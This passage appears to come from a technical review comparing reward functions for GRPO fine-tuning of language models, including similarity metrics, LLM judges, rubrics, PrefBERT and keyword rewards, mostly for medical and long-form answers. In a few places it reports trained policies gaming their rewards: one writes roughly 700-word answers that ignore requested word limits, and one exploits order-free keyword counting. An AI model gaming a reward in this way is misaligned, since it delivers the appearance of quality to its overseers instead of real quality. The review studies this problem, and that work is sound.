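| Exact match | 24.1 | 61.8 |
| Average of the two | 39.7 | 69.8 |

These results mainly show that the policy learned to do well on the scores it was trained on. The exact-match score, which Zhang and colleagues describe as continuous and word-level, is a questionable measure of medical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 scores 41.5 on it, below the untrained 3B model, even though R1 is much larger and beats that model on all three multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues credit much of their exact-match gain to the format reward, which taught the policy to put a concise answer in the right place.

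### What a threshold does under GRPO

Using a threshold to turn a similarity score into a reward of 1 or −1 stops GRPO from magnifying trivial differences between good answers, because those answers all get the same reward. However, a nearly correct answer that falls just below the threshold gets the same reward as nonsense, and two answers on opposite sides of the threshold get opposite rewards even if their scores differ by 0.01.

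A pass/fail reward gives a model almost nothing to learn from if the threshold is too high. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared several ways of turning an LLM judge's grades into rewards, using 6,000 rollouts in groups of six. Under a pass/fail reward, only 21 rollouts (0.35%) passed and the rest got zero, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups would have produced any update. The same would happen with a similarity score if as few answers passed the threshold.

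Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, dealt with this by starting with a lower threshold and raising it during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on three tasks, one of which was describing chest X-rays. Before applying the threshold, they combined three scores:

$$S = 0.6\,S_{\text{embedding}} + 0.28\,S_{\text{entailment}} + 0.12\,S_{\text{entities}}.$$

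The embedding score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole texts, and it allows for different wording. The entailment score comes from a model that predicts whether one text follows from or contradicts the other. The model is applied in both directions and should detect a missing "no" in "no fluid around the lungs". The entity score is an $F_1$ over the named items that a standard language-processing program finds in the two texts, and it should detect a wrong or missing name.

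The threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8 during training. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a rollout with no credit for entailment can reach at most 0.72, which is enough to pass at the start of training but not at the end. A rollout with no matching entities can still score as high as 0.88, so wrong names make a rollout fail only if they also lower the other scores.

On the X-ray task, this reward alone raised single-word BLEU only from 0.116 to 0.118, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 0.340. The reward probably helped so little because the starting model almost never wrote a report good enough to pass, so nearly every rollout got −1. Yan and colleagues then gave the policy the beginning of each reference report and made it write only the rest, shortening the given part as training went on, much as MIXER had done in 2015. Together with the rising threshold and extra weight for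 hard examples, this change brought BLEU to 0.334.

The full method also preserved more of the model's other abilities than fine-tuning did. On a general test of images and text, it scored 0.501, compared with 0.512 for the starting model and 0.411 after fine-tuning. This advantage probably comes more from the training method than from the three-part score. All the measures of report quality were text-similarity metrics, so the results don't show whether the descriptions were clinically correct.

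### Scores that use medical knowledge

General-purpose embeddings may not capture which differences matter to a doctor. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) used CXR-BERT, which was trained to give similar vectors to sections of the same X-ray report and dissimilar vectors to sections of different reports. In the paper's example sentences, the model's cosine similarity stayed high when only the wording changed and fell when the location or disease was wrong. Specialised training can therefore make embeddings reflect some of these differences better, but a few chosen sentences don't show how reliably it does so.

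Another option is to compare medical concepts directly. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) used a medical vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a code, while "heparin" and "warfarin", two blood thinners, have separate ones. The reward is the $F_1$ score between the codes in the rollout and those in the reference, which fixes both errors in the earlier example.

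Concept overlap ignores how the concepts relate, so an answer that names the right drugs and diseases in a nonsensical order can score well. Tanna and Jindal gave concept overlap a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an LLM judge and 0.1 for a penalty on padding and repetition. The program that finds the codes also makes mistakes; on a labelled sample, 78% of the codes it assigned were right, and it found 67% of those it should have.

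They tested the parts separately on a 3.8-billion-parameter model, keeping the padding penalty in every run:

| Training | Exact match | Word-overlap $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, concept overlap | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, LLM judge | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| GRPO, both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Concept overlap alone did worse than SFT, and only the combination beat SFT on both measures. Its exact-match differences from SFT and from the judge alone were not statistically significant with 500 test questions. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO training collapsed at every setting tested, and plain SFT scored 0.775, higher than any of the GRPO results.

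The judge term is also strange. The judge assigns a probability to each grade from 0 to 5, and the term is meant to reward answers for which those probabilities concentrate on high grades. But the formula as printed measures only how concentrated they are, so an answer given a grade of 0 with probability 1 would get the same reward as one given a grade of 5 with probability 1. If the training code follows the formula, the gain from combining the two rewards is hard to interpret.

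A clinically meaningful score can also be hard to train on. *REVA-PO* (2026) compared BLEU with two scores designed for X-ray reports, one based on diagnostic labels and the other on clinical entities and their relations. The label score varied widely between rollouts for the same image, and the policy repeatedly collapsed early when trained on it. *REVA-PO* used BLEU as its final reward.

### LLM verifiers and rubrics in 2026

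Much of the recent medical work has an LLM compare the answer with the reference. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions in 13 languages and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 1 for clinical equivalence to the reference. They wanted to accept paraphrases and give partial credit for sound reasoning, to give the policy a smoother learning signal. An embedding-based reward could also do both, but an LLM can in principle detect when one wrong word makes the answer false.

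Their 7B model answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.6% for the instruct model they started from. The gain also reflects SFT, separate rewards for format and for answering in the right language, and a curriculum that moved from widely used languages to rarer ones. The main comparisons are with other models, so they don't show how a similarity reward would have performed in the same setup.

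In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a rubric listing what a good answer to the question should contain. They point out that two medical answers can express the same content differently, and that one unsafe claim can spoil an otherwise useful answer. Three language models proposed criteria for each question, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. A judge then gave each answer 1 for every criterion it met, 0 for every one it missed and −1 for every one it got wrong.

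The separate mark for errors addresses a weakness of similarity scores. Omitting a drug's dose and giving the wrong dose may change cosine similarity by a similar amount, but the wrong dose is far more dangerous. But averaging the marks partly restores the problem, because an answer that meets two criteria and gets a third wrong has the same average as one that meets one and omits the other two.

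Zhu and colleagues tested their 4B model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 6.3 before training, between 23.6 and 26.0 with rubrics from a single model, and 32.7 with the consensus rubrics. Marking errors separately raised the score to 36.4, and a method for breaking ties brought it to 39.0. Some other abilities declined. For example, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 87.3% to 74.7%. Two medical experts rated the consensus criteria as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model, but this rating did not cover the trained model's answers.

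Other designs give similarity little weight or do not use it. *RSIMed* (2026) gives embedding similarity a weight of only 0.05, while four grades from a judge have a combined weight of 0.55. *GEMeX-RMCoT* (2025) does not use BLEU, on the grounds that BLEU captures essential medical content poorly, and instead has a 70-billion-parameter medical model score the reference and the rollout. The rollout earns the reward if the two scores are close.

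A better comparison with the reference doesn't help if the reference is only one of several good answers. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) acknowledges that an oncologist's documented plan may not be the only defensible treatment, but its judge still grades the recommended treatment against that plan. Taveekitworachai and colleagues had a model list several possible answers to each of 1,149 exam questions, and found that 43 of the lists marked wrong contained an answer that experts considered valid. The share is small, but exam writers try to give each question one best answer, and real cases may not have one.

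### Ratings by clinicians

Pappone, Zhang, Yan and their colleagues all evaluated similarity rewards with automatic scores or LLM judges. The most relevant study with clinicians' ratings used a different reward. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B medical model on records from a Chinese hospital to write a diagnosis, a treatment plan and the reasoning behind them. They then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding it for giving the correct type of infertility, treatment, drug regimen and starting dose.

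GRPO had the best average results on the automatic measures, but two specialists tended to prefer the SFT model. In 100 cases, they compared both models' responses with the plan in the patient's record, without knowing which was which. They chose the SFT response as best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO response 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%. The SFT model's ratings were higher for reasoning and the feasibility of its treatments, while the difference in diagnostic accuracy was not significant.

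Liu and colleagues call the result exploratory because there were only two raters, both co-authors, and their agreement was marginal. It is still a warning for studies that use only automatic scores. The reward covered neither the reasoning nor the initial diagnosis, which they left out because it consists of long sentences. A similarity reward might have helped with those parts of the response, but the study didn't test one. The specialists preferred the SFT model even though they found unsupported or wrong information in 18.5% of its responses, compared with 15% of the GRPO responses.

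## Long-form answers: fixed metrics against a small scorer trained on ratings

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer. Li and colleagues trained small models on everyday long-form prompts, such as whether an infinite echo is possible or how to improve customer service, and compared four rewards. Two were fixed formulas, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and the other two were a 3-billion-parameter reward model and PrefBERT, a much smaller network that they trained to rate a response against a reference answer. GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with PrefBERT and the reward model, and rated those trained on the fixed metrics below the models they started from. Human raters also liked the PrefBERT policy, but they disliked the one trained with the reward model and didn't rate the fixed-metric policies below their starting models.

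### How PrefBERT scores a response

PrefBERT needs a reference answer, as ROUGE-L and BERTScore do, but it learns what to reward from rated examples. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, an encoder (a network that outputs vectors rather than text) with 150 million parameters. Its input is the reference followed by the response, with a marker between them, so each token's vector can depend on both texts. BERTScore instead encodes the two texts separately and then matches their tokens. Encoding them together means PrefBERT can in principle learn which differences between them matter.

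The encoder summarises the pair in one vector $\mathbf{h}$, and a final layer with learned weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ turns it into a score:

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Each training example comes with a rating $s$ from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues rescale to $r = (s-1)/4$, so that a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. Training minimises the mean squared error over $N$ examples,

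$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2,$$

and GRPO then uses $\hat{r}$ as the reward.

This loss doesn't force the score to depend on the reference. If the highly rated responses share a recognisable style, the network can reduce its error by giving that style higher scores. PrefBERT also doesn't receive the prompt, so it can detect whether a response breaks a word limit only indirectly, by comparing the response with the reference.

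PrefBERT's training set had 19,000 examples from two sources. One was *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), which contains 40,000 human scores for models' answers on six question-answering datasets. The other was *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), which contains no human ratings. It reuses responses from *Prometheus*, arranged in pairs, along with their scores. For that earlier paper, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write responses to 20,000 instructions, targeting each score from 1 to 5 in turn, and used the target score as the rating. Li and colleagues don't give the proportions of the two sources, so it's unclear how far PrefBERT reflects human taste and how far it reflects GPT-4's.

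It probably helped that *Prometheus* kept the responses at each score in the GPT-4 data to about the same length, so that a network trained on them would not learn to give long answers higher scores.

Li and colleagues have released the PrefBERT weights under an open licence as the UMD Small Intelligence Lab's *RewardPreferenceBert*. The file is about 600 megabytes.

### The four-reward experiment

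The 29,536 training prompts came from ELI5, LongForm and Alpaca. ELI5 contains questions and answers from the Reddit forum that Krishna and colleagues had used. LongForm pairs existing texts, such as Wikipedia articles and Stack Exchange posts, with instructions that a language model wrote for each text to answer. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote the Alpaca references. Reference answers averaged 185 words.

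The policies were the 1.5B and 3B instruct versions of Qwen2.5. Training made one pass over the prompts, with four rollouts per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The learned reward model, GRM-Llama-3B, scored each rollout from the prompt and the response alone. Its developers had trained it on about 80,000 preference pairs. Li and colleagues also ran three passes of SFT on the same references.

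GPT-4 rated answers to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the authors rated a smaller sample without seeing which model wrote each answer.

| Training | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | GPT-4 rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Average words, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
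| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO, 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

By GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT did as well as a reward model 20 times its size, and the 3B policy trained with PrefBERT scored higher than Qwen's 7B instruct model (3.69). Training the 1.5B policy on fixed metrics lowered the share of its answers rated 4 or 5 from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore.

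GPT-4 is not an independent judge of PrefBERT, though, because part of PrefBERT's training data reflects GPT-4's standards for good and bad answers. The policies' instructions also listed nearly the same criteria as GPT-4's instructions: accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the study by Liang, Li and colleagues, reports the same GPT-4 ranking of the 3B policies but much smaller gaps between their scores. The policy trained with PrefBERT scores 3.31, only 0.11 above the starting model, compared with a gain of 0.39 in the later version.

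### What the human ratings can support

GPT-4 rated the starting 3B model above the policy trained with BERTScore, and that policy above the one trained with ROUGE-L. The human averages are in the opposite order, although the differences are tiny. The paper therefore overstates the agreement when it describes the human ratings as closely matching GPT-4's, apart from those for the policy trained with the reward model.

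They may also rest on fewer answers than the paper states. Li and colleagues report 150 prompts, 50 from each collection, but some of their percentages are impossible with that number. For example, the reported shares of answers rated at least 4 are 41.46% for the BERTScore policy and 13.41% for the SFT model, which match 34 and 11 answers out of 82. The draft has the same average ratings but describes 450 prompts.

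If ratings typically vary by about a point from one answer to the next, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The gaps among the starting model and the policies trained with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and PrefBERT are then small enough to be noise. Only the SFT model and the policy trained with the reward model are clearly worse.

However, PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 may be wrong, because it is lower than the ratings on all three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If the separate ratings are right, PrefBERT leads ROUGE-L by roughly 0.3 instead of 0.05, which would be reasonable evidence that people preferred it. PrefBERT also has the highest share of answers rated 4 or 5, at 51%, compared with about 42% for each fixed metric and 38% for the starting model.

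The annotators also ranked answers from seven models, and the results were less favorable to PrefBERT. The policy trained on it had an estimated win rate of 17.4%, against 17.1% for the one trained on ROUGE-L. Even the policy trained on the reward model had a higher win rate than the starting model, 14.8% to 12.6%.

### The reward model's drift to long answers

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about the policy trained on the learned reward model, and length is the obvious reason. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT and 194 before training. By step 60 it was writing up to the 1,024-token limit, and its reward then levelled off at around 0.6.

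Annotators found these answers wordy, and Liang and colleagues describe worse problems. Some answers broke off partway through or contained Chinese characters. Some summaries were longer than the passages they summarised. When a prompt asked for a set number of words, usually under 100, the policy wrote about 700 every time. GPT-4 was instructed to value conciseness, but it still gave this policy the highest average score of any trained model.

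The draft includes a prompt that asks for 66 words in support of a petition to save a television series, with two answers scored by all four rewards:

| Score | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3B reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Only the reward model scores the long answer clearly higher than the short one. PrefBERT scores the short one higher, possibly because the reference had 66 words or because PrefBERT's training data was balanced by length.

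This drift doesn't happen with every learned reward model. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, its answers averaged 701 tokens, compared with 922 after training with BLEU. The difference between the two studies could come from Chang and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens per rollout, which left less room for drift, or from the different reward models.

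### What the PrefBERT policy learned to write

The PrefBERT policy used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training. The SFT model, which was trained to imitate the references, used it in only 16%. PrefBERT must therefore have rewarded something other than resemblance to the references, and a likely candidate is a preference for well-organised, GPT-4-like answers. Scoring rollouts against references for the wrong prompts would show how much PrefBERT's scores depend on the reference.

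Li and colleagues credit the PrefBERT policy with better fluency and closer attention to instructions, based on 26 examples that they chose because annotators had preferred its answer to the starting model's. The five printed samples are not very convincing, since all of them begin with "Certainly!" and several read like advertising copy. One prompt asks for three sentences on who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The starting model answers in exactly three, with a short biography of a film actor, but the paper presents this as a failure to follow instructions. The PrefBERT policy describes a technology entrepreneur, and the paper praises the answer's depth. Nobody seems to have checked whether either biography is true.

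### Whether the training signal was too weak

Li and colleagues think ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave the 3B policy too weak a signal to learn from. During training, the average reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore. They found the resulting answers generic and sometimes repetitive. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, both policies defined each term instead.

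The evidence for repetition comes only from ROUGE-L, where the share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. With BERTScore, it stayed at about 4.6%. The evidence for generic answers is a handful of samples, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also answered the categorisation prompt with three definitions, in much the same words. An overlap reward may favour vague answers, since stock phrases match many possible references, but these samples don't show that training caused the vagueness.

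A rise of 0.05 is also not small for ROUGE-L. It equals 5 points on Krishna and colleagues' scale for ELI5, where 5 points separated an answer to a random question from a human answer. In the 2017 summarisation study, a gain of 3.6 points was enough to ruin readability. The rise of 0.25 in BERTScore is even harder to call small, because the two petition answers differed by only 0.02. If the scoring program depended on the required tags, part of this rise might come from the policy learning to put its answer in them.

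A narrow range of scores also does not by itself make the signal weak, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group of only the two petition answers, ROUGE-L and PrefBERT would produce identical advantages. BERTScore would reverse them because it ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* supports the weak-signal diagnosis with a proof that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward varies little between the starting policy's responses, however accurately it ranks them. But the same rescaling offsets much of this slowdown, unless most of the variation is noise. The reward curves don't measure how much of it is noise, because they track the average reward over time instead of the differences within each group.

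The results for the 3B policy fit a weak or noisy signal. After training on BERTScore, its answers had almost the same length, formatting and repetition as before, and its GPT-4 rating fell by only 0.10. The 1.5B policy is harder to explain this way because it changed a lot and got worse. Noisy updates can degrade a model, as random rewards did to one of Chang and colleagues' policies, but the metrics may also have consistently rewarded changes that made the smaller policy worse.

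### Reddit references, small groups and instruct models

The reference answers from Reddit are casual and sometimes wrong, and Li and colleagues blame them for part of SFT's poor results. These references may also explain why the fixed metrics failed, in which case the damage should be concentrated on ELI5. The table shows the change in GPT-4's rating relative to the starting model.

| Policy and training | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
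|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ROUGE-L | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| 3B, BERTScore | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 3B, SFT | −1.71 | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| 1.5B, ROUGE-L | −0.95 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| 1.5B, BERTScore | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| 1.5B, SFT | −1.43 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

For the 1.5B policy, the damage is far worse on ELI5, and nearly as bad as after SFT. The smaller policy seems to have learned to write like a Reddit user. For the 3B policy, the losses are small and about equal across the collections, so Reddit can't be the main reason it failed to improve. The comparison is imperfect because each policy trained on all three collections and could carry habits from one to another. In the draft, training went through the collections in order and finished with ELI5, which would make ELI5's influence stronger.

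SFT lowered GPT-4's ratings on all three collections, which suggests that the references were generally worse, at least as GPT-4 rates them, than what the instruct models already wrote. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the references improved every model, and so did BLEU. A fixed metric may therefore help only when imitating the references would also help. PrefBERT used the references from the three collections and still improved both policies, possibly because it mostly rewards general quality and uses the reference as a rough guide.

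Groups of four are a less likely cause. They give a noisier estimate of the average reward than groups of eight, which could hurt an unreliable metric more than a good one. But noise also averages out over prompts, and Li and colleagues had many more prompts. Their runs produced about 118,000 rollouts each. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, or about 8,000 rollouts if they made one pass, in the run where BERTScore raised a base model's benchmark average by nearly 10 points.

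Starting from instruct models probably matters more. Unlike the base models that Chang and colleagues trained, an instruct model rarely gives off-topic answers, so the metric has to separate decent answers from better ones, which is where ROUGE-L and BERTScore are weakest. Training the same instruct models with PrefBERT as the reward produced better answers, so the models did have room to improve.

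The effects of the starting model's strength and the references' quality are hard to separate, because a better model has less to gain from any given reference. Training the same instruct models with ROUGE-L rewards and references from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would help separate them. If the models improved, the old references were the main problem. If they didn't, ROUGE-L probably can't rank the answers of a model that already follows instructions.

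## How BLEU compares with newer reward models and keyword rewards

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings of Li and colleagues' instruct models, but either the metrics or the weak references could have been the cause. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps separate the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BLEU as the reward and GPT-4o mini's answers as the references. SFT on those references raised the model's benchmark average from 40.9 to 43.1, but training with BLEU lowered it to 39.4. Good references therefore don't seem to be enough to make BLEU a useful reward for a model that already follows instructions.

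Most of the loss came from IFEval, which consists of instructions about wording and format that a program can check. Accuracy there fell from 76.8% to 69.2%, while the score on Arena-Hard rose from 34.3 to 39.6. Some of the loss may have come from noise in the BLEU scores. In a control run, random rewards cut the same model's average to 12.7 but barely changed the two Qwen base models, so Llama seems to have been fragile under these training settings.

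### BLEU against six alternatives

BLEU was only a baseline in this study, which mainly presents a keyword reward called RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). The training data were 10,000 prompts drawn at random from 100,000 open-ended instructions. GRPO training ran for one pass over these prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and SFT ran for three passes.

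The learned reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which led a standard ranking of reward models in September 2025. For rubric grading, GPT-4o mini checked each rollout against a list of criteria. Another baseline, RLPR, also uses the reference answer, but computes its reward from the probabilities the policy assigns to the reference's tokens.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
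|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, rubric grading | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, all 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Each number is an average over five benchmarks and three runs. Four benchmarks use percentages, but MT-Bench uses ratings out of 10, so it hardly affects the average. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

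BLEU scored lowest of these methods on all three models, about 5 to 6 points below the reward model and 3 to 5 below SFT on the same prompts. The references can't be the main problem, because SFT, RLPR and RLVRR all got better results from the same source. On the 7B model, more than three quarters of BLEU's gap with the reward model came from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares whole answers with those of another model.

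On four other tests, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, BLEU had mixed effects. The average rose from 65.7 to 68.0 on the 3B model and from 74.9 to 75.8 on the 7B model, but fell from 69.3 to 68.6 on Llama. Some individual scores fell even where the average rose, such as the 3B model's on code (66.5 to 62.8) and the 7B model's on mathematics (69.4 to 68.0). On the knowledge test, the 3B model scored 67.2 after training with BLEU, close to its starting score of 66.8, but only 60.4 after SFT on all 100,000 prompts.

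RLVRR did best on all three models, but it beat SFT trained on ten times as many prompts by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. The abstract somewhat overstates this lead by calling it substantial.

### How the keyword reward works

BLEU gives as much credit for a stock phrase as for the fact that answers the question. RLVRR is meant to score only the words that matter. Before training, GPT-4o mini lists the key points that an answer to the prompt must cover. It then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point. On average, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference.

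Training itself needs no LLM to do the scoring. For each key point, a program finds the keywords in the reference and in the rollout and lists them in order of appearance, including repeats. If $K_m$ is the reference's list for key point $m$ and $K'_m$ is the rollout's, the content reward over $M$ key points is

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_m, K'_m)}{\max(|K_m|, |K'_m|)},$$

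where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L.

Suppose the museum question has two key points, the opening time (keyword "nine") and the days (keyword "weekdays"). "On weekdays the doors open at nine" matches both keywords and scores 1. "The museum opens at ten on weekdays" matches only "weekdays" and scores 0.5. This ranks the correct answer above the false one, which BLEU and ROUGE-L both failed to do. But if the LLM puts both keywords under one key point, their order counts. The correct paraphrase then has "weekdays, nine" where the reference has "nine, weekdays", so it scores 0.5 and ties with the false answer.

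Dividing by the longer list discourages repetition, so a rollout that contains "nine" three times gets 1/3 for the opening time. The method uses three references per prompt and takes the best match for each key point.

The score still doesn't account for how the words between the keywords change the meaning, so "The museum never opens at nine on weekdays" gets full marks. An answer that gives the time as "9" gets no credit for it unless the LLM also listed the numeral as a keyword.

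A separate style reward covers length and layout. For each reference, GPT-4o mini writes three to six short Python functions, each of which checks one property, such as word count, number of paragraphs or use of headings. With $c_n$ equal to 1 if the rollout passes check $n$ and 0 if it fails,

$$r_{\text{style}} = \sum_n w_n c_n,$$

where GPT-4o mini also chooses the weights $w_n$, which add up to 1. The final reward is the average of content and style.

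As a quality check, Jiang and colleagues scored each reference against its own keywords and functions, and dropped the prompt if both scores were below 0.7. A reference should get full marks on this check, so a low score suggests that the keywords don't appear in the text or that the code is faulty.

### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the reward one at a time on the 3B model:

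| Reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords chosen without key points | 30.2 |
| Equal weights for the style checks | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by TF-IDF | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |

TF-IDF is an old formula that picks words frequent in one text but rare in others. The order of the keywords also matters, since counting them without regard to order led to reward exploitation and an average of 17.8.

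The content reward produces most of the improvement, though style checks alone nearly double the base model's score of 9.6. More surprisingly, training with random keywords gives an average 3.2 points higher than BLEU's and slightly higher than that of SFT on the same prompts, even though the only selection was to remove common words such as "the" first. Choosing good keywords therefore accounts for about 4 points of RLVRR's 7-point lead over BLEU. The other 3 might come from the style checks or from ignoring common words. Training with BLEU plus the style checks would help separate these two explanations, but the study didn't test that combination.

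The style reward mainly helps on benchmarks where an LLM judge compares whole answers. Removing it lowers the Arena-Hard score from 35.3 to 28.5 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.7 to 19.6. The score on IFEval, which checks format with a program, falls only from 37.7 to 36.6. The style reward thus seems to teach the policy less about following formatting instructions than about producing a layout that the judge rates highly. The layout comes from GPT-4o mini and the judge is GPT-4.1 mini, so the two models may share some preferences.

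The advantage of keyword rewards over reward models also depends on the quality of the references. When the weaker Llama3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o mini for both writing the references and extracting the keywords, RLVRR averaged 28.9. That is still about 4 points better than SFT on the same kind of references, but about the same as the learned reward model, which scored 28.8 without using references.

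Some evidence suggests that RLVRR generalizes better than SFT. The SFT model's answers had higher BLEU scores against the references than the RLVRR model's on training prompts, but slightly lower scores on new prompts. The RLVRR model's answers also made better training data than the references. The base model averaged 29.2 after SFT on 10,000 of these answers, compared with 26.7 after SFT on the references. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such answers are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the base model already writes.

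The keyword reward also works alongside a verifier. When the 3B model was trained on 5,000 mathematics problems scored by a rule and 5,000 open-ended prompts scored by RLVRR, it reached 51.9 on mathematics, the same as after training on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its open-ended average was 30.7, nearly as high as after training on open-ended prompts alone. With the learned reward model scoring the open-ended prompts instead, the model reached 50.4 on mathematics and averaged 28.2 on open-ended tasks.

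### Why BLEU looked better in the earlier experiments

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, BLEU came within 1.3 points of a reward model on Qwen2.5-7B. For Jiang and colleagues, it finished 5.7 points behind on the same base model. Part of this conflict comes from the benchmarks, because the second set spreads the models out much more. A fairer comparison is the share of the reward model's gain that BLEU also achieves:

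| Base model | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 of 6.1 points (61%) | 14.2 of 19.2 points (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 of 11.6 points (89%) | 20.0 of 25.7 points (78%) |

By this measure, BLEU did relatively better in the second study than in the first on the 3B model, and relatively worse on the 7B. The measure is crude because much of any gain comes from the base model learning to answer the prompt at all. The first study also has only one run per setting. Still, the two sets of results are much closer than they look from the point gaps.

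The two studies can be compared directly on one benchmark, Arena-Hard. Both used its original prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and the same older GPT-4 model as the baseline. Qwen's own instruct models scored nearly the same in both studies, so the measurements seem compatible.

| Training | 3B, Chang and colleagues | 3B, Jiang and colleagues | 7B, Chang and colleagues | 7B, Jiang and colleagues |
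|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 11.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 12.8 | 33.7 | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| SFT, longest run on the GRPO prompts | 15.6 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| Developer's instruct model | 18.9 | 19.3 | 37.9 | 37.1 |

BLEU scored about 15 points higher in the study where it supposedly did badly, and it beat the instruct models there. Every method did better in that study, but on the 7B model, the reward model and SFT improved much more than BLEU did.

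Several differences between the studies could explain this, and only some of them have been the subject of a separate test:

| Difference | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest BLEU | 10,000 at random | For BLEU only |
| References | Tulu 3, partly human | GPT-4o mini | Only with a 512-token limit |
| Rollout limit | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | None |
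| 8B reward model | Skywork v0.2 | Skywork V2 | None |
| Passes of SFT | One or eight | Three | One against eight |
| Llama starting point | Base model after SFT | Official instruct model | None |

The choice of prompts is the best-supported explanation for the 7B result. In the smaller runs by Chang and colleagues, models trained with BLEU scored 4.6 points higher when trained on the hardest prompts than on random ones. With the hardest prompts, BLEU beat the reward model by about 1 point. They never trained with the reward model on random prompts, but if it did as well there as on the hardest ones, BLEU would trail it by about 3 points.

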